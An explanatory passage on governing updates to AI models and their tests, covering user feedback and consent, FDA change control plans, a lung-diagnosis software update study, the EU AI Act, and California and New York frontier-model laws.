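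Who should judge also depends on the question. Experts should decide matters of fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, because a wrong answer is still wrong if most users prefer it. Users are better judges of whether an explanation is clear, and when their tastes differ, a personal setting may suit them better than a vote. Neither group can settle what the company should allow, such as whether a chatbot should help someone investigate an ex-husband's finances, so those decisions belong in the specification.

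Companies can ask the public how models should behave. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on this question, in a project it called collective alignment. Respondents' views largely matched OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

A survey like this can include people who would never send feedback, but it measures the views of small groups imprecisely. If 20 of 1,000 respondents come from one country, the margin of error for that country is about 22 percentage points either way. The public also had no power to decide on changes, because OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on. A company that wants to give public input more weight could promise in advance to publish every proposed change and explain any it rejects.

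### Consent and privacy

A user who reports a bad answer wants it fixed, but may not agree to let the company train models on the conversation or keep it as a test for years. A company should ask about these uses separately and say how long it will keep the text. This matters especially for regression tests, since Anthropic advises keeping tests of past incidents permanently.

Conversations also mention people who never agreed to have their information used. The customer who asks about her ex-husband's credit score may give his name and debts. Removing names helps, but other details can still identify someone, such as a rare illness combined with a small town. For a test, the team can usually write a new question that keeps the cause of the failure and changes the personal details. It should then check that the faulty version of the model still fails on the new question, in case one of the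 original details had caused the problem.

People may later change their minds, and EU data protection law gives them a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. If that data is in a test, the team can delete the test fairly easily, then note the deletion in the change record and rescore the versions it still compares. Training data is harder to remove because deleting the text doesn't erase what the model learned from it. This is another reason to record which data went into each version.

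Respecting consent also changes what the tests measure. Suppose 40% of users let the company read their conversations, and the model fails in 4% of those conversations. If it fails in 8% of the other users' conversations, its true failure rate is 6.4%, assuming users in both groups use it equally often. As with unreported failures, weighting can't correct this. The company should still respect users' refusals and say which users its figures describe. It could also pay volunteers from underrepresented groups to try the product.

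### Planned changes to medical devices

US medical regulation has the most developed rules for changing a model and testing the result. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a device at one point in time and expects a new application for any significant change. Since 2022, US law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without another application.

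The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a first final version in December 2024. In the 2024 text, FDA asks manufacturers to specify the following:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer specifies |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | A limited list of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether software will make them automatically |
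| Data | How it will collect and label new data, and how it will keep test data away from developers |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining |
| Performance tests | The measures, statistical methods and acceptance criteria for each change |
| Release | How it will install updates, inform users and monitor results |
| Impact | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others |

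In the section on data, FDA says that test data should be independent of training data and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics. FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it. It also asks how manufacturers decide on the correct answer, resolve disagreements between doctors, and prevent tampering with the data.

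If an update fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the update. It may test again only if an investigation shows that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the testing equipment. It therefore can't loosen the criteria after seeing the results.

FDA gives invented examples of what a plan does and doesn't allow:

| Device and planned change | Can go ahead | Needs a new application |
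|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor: fewer false alarms | Retraining reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the agreed margin | The model can now predict an emergency before it starts, and the manufacturer wants to say so |
| Skin analysis: more cameras | Two new smartphones meet the agreed specifications | The software uses a heat-sensing camera, or gives its results directly to patients |
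| Ventilator advice: better results for one group of patients | Retraining passes the agreed tests | The same retraining, but the manufacturer used a different method to decide what was correct |

The ventilator example is the most relevant to test drift. FDA had agreed to the change in the model, but the manufacturer changed the standard for judging it, and that alone required a new application. Changes to the plan generally require one too. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be breaking the law, and FDA can seize the device.

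A manufacturer with an authorised plan is still responsible after release. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the newer guidance, update procedures should cover monitoring in real use, what will trigger that monitoring, and plans for returning to an earlier version.

To prevent gradual decline, FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified version. The comparison with the original limits how far a device can fall below its starting performance, but the device can still lose gains from earlier updates. If each comparison allows a drop of up to 5 points, a device that had improved from 80% to 90% could slip to 86% and then to 82%, passing both comparisons each time.

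Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. The U.S. Code requires this comparison to use the version of the existing device that FDA reviewed, not one that its manufacturer later changed under a plan. Otherwise, bio-creep could spread from one company's device to the next. Makers can use a changed version for comparison once FDA has cleared it in a later application.

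### An update to lung software

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only a chest scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when this information is missing.

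The plan had set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes Fibresolve, tested both versions of the software on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data. Doctors had settled each diagnosis by discussion, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients, so the reference diagnoses didn't depend on either version.

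| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 would have passed even with a margin of 2 points. The published percentages imply that it corrected eight of the earlier version's diagnoses and got two wrong that had been right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The study is therefore good evidence that the update did no serious harm overall, but weak evidence that it helped.

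The 10-point margin was generous, since a version that lost 10 points of sensitivity would miss almost a quarter of the cases that version 1 caught. The overall figures also hide the lack of improvement among patients whose lung capacity was still fairly normal. In that group, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases.

The company had already used these 300 patients to validate version 1. Using them once more probably did little harm, especially because the developers trained version 2 on other people. After several more updates, though, the company would need new patients, as with any reused test set.

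### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act also allows companies to plan changes in advance. Its strictest rules for products on the market apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or evaluates whether someone can repay a loan. Most general chatbots are not high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk systems that are not part of another product, the provider can do this assessment itself.

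A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation, but notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description must be. A lender that plans to "retrain monthly on recent loans" may therefore not know whether the plan also covers a new source of data about applicants.

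For systems that keep learning after release, Article 15 of the Act requires providers to remove or reduce the risk of "feedback loops", a term it uses more narrowly than usual to mean biased outputs influencing the system's later inputs. For example, a lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. If its software wrongly rejects people from one district, the new training data will contain few borrowers from that district whose repayments could reveal the mistake. The lender could approve a small random sample of borderline applicants to get some evidence about them.

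Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. They must collect and analyse performance data under a written plan to check that the systems still meet the requirements. A team that already reads random conversations and records each version's failures would have much of the necessary data.

These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those that are part of regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay gives standards bodies time to explain how providers can comply.

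### Frontier models in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

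The law sets no fixed measure of "substantially modified" and instead requires these large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. This makes the decision visible, but it still lets a company treat each update in a long series of small ones as too minor to report. A company could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it reported on, rather than with the previous version.

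New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the California law, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports rather than a regulator's approval of each update.

### Which rules reach the tests

Most of these rules are about changes to a model or product. They affect the tests to different degrees:

| Rule | Changes to the model | Changes to the tests |
|---|---|---|
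| FDA change plan | Allowed if the plan describes them and they pass its tests | Usually need a new application if they depart from the plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment if the change is substantial and unplanned | Providers must define measures and thresholds before testing and document the results, but a changed test alone is probably not a substantial modification |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model | A large developer must publish and justify material changes to its safety framework within 30 days |

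The California rule would probably apply if a developer raised the level of dangerous capability that triggers extra safeguards, because that threshold belongs in the framework. It would not normally apply if the developer changed the expected answers in a helpfulness test. So for most chatbots, no regulator will notice if a team relabels ten failures as passes, and the main protection is the company's own division of authority.

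### Approval in advance or the developer's discretion

Prior approval can delay useful repairs. If a fault causes ten harmful answers a week, about 130 more will occur during a three-month review of the fix. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, argues that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. Developers also know their products well and can respond to faults that nobody predicted.

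Leaving everything to the developer creates a different problem. The same company can choose the test cases, write the answers, select the judge and set the margin, then announce that its update passed. People outside the company usually see only the final score, so they can't check these choices.

Change plans are meant to combine speed with outside review, but few manufacturers use them. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised in the US from 2023 to 2025 had one. The study's researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unknown. Some manufacturers may not expect to make significant changes. Public information about the plans is also incomplete, covering all four elements the researchers looked for in only 72% of cases.

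There is little direct evidence about chatbots. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, apparently none of which used generative AI. The same report describes a dispute over whether the FDA's existing powers are enough or it needs new ones, particularly to monitor devices after release.

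A plan that lists every change in advance works best for a product with a narrow purpose. The makers of a lung scanner can say beforehand that they will add the patient's age as an input, but a chatbot team can't list the complaints it will get next year. The FDA's patient monitor example shows that even an unexpected benefit can fall outside a plan.

The team can specify in advance how it will test any change it makes, including the margins, the separation of test data, the method for settling correct answers and the conditions for withdrawing an update. Developers could then choose their fixes and release them quickly, but they would need someone else's approval to change the tests. Letting developers change the tests on their own is the most dangerous part of giving them discretion, and this rule removes it while keeping most of the speed.

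The greater the possible harm, the more independent that other person needs to be. For a writing assistant, a colleague from another team is probably enough. For a product that advises on medicines or decides who gets a loan, an outside body should approve the testing rules and hold the sealed set. Outsiders cost money and need access to the model. They can also make mistakes, so they should keep the same kind of change record as everyone else.
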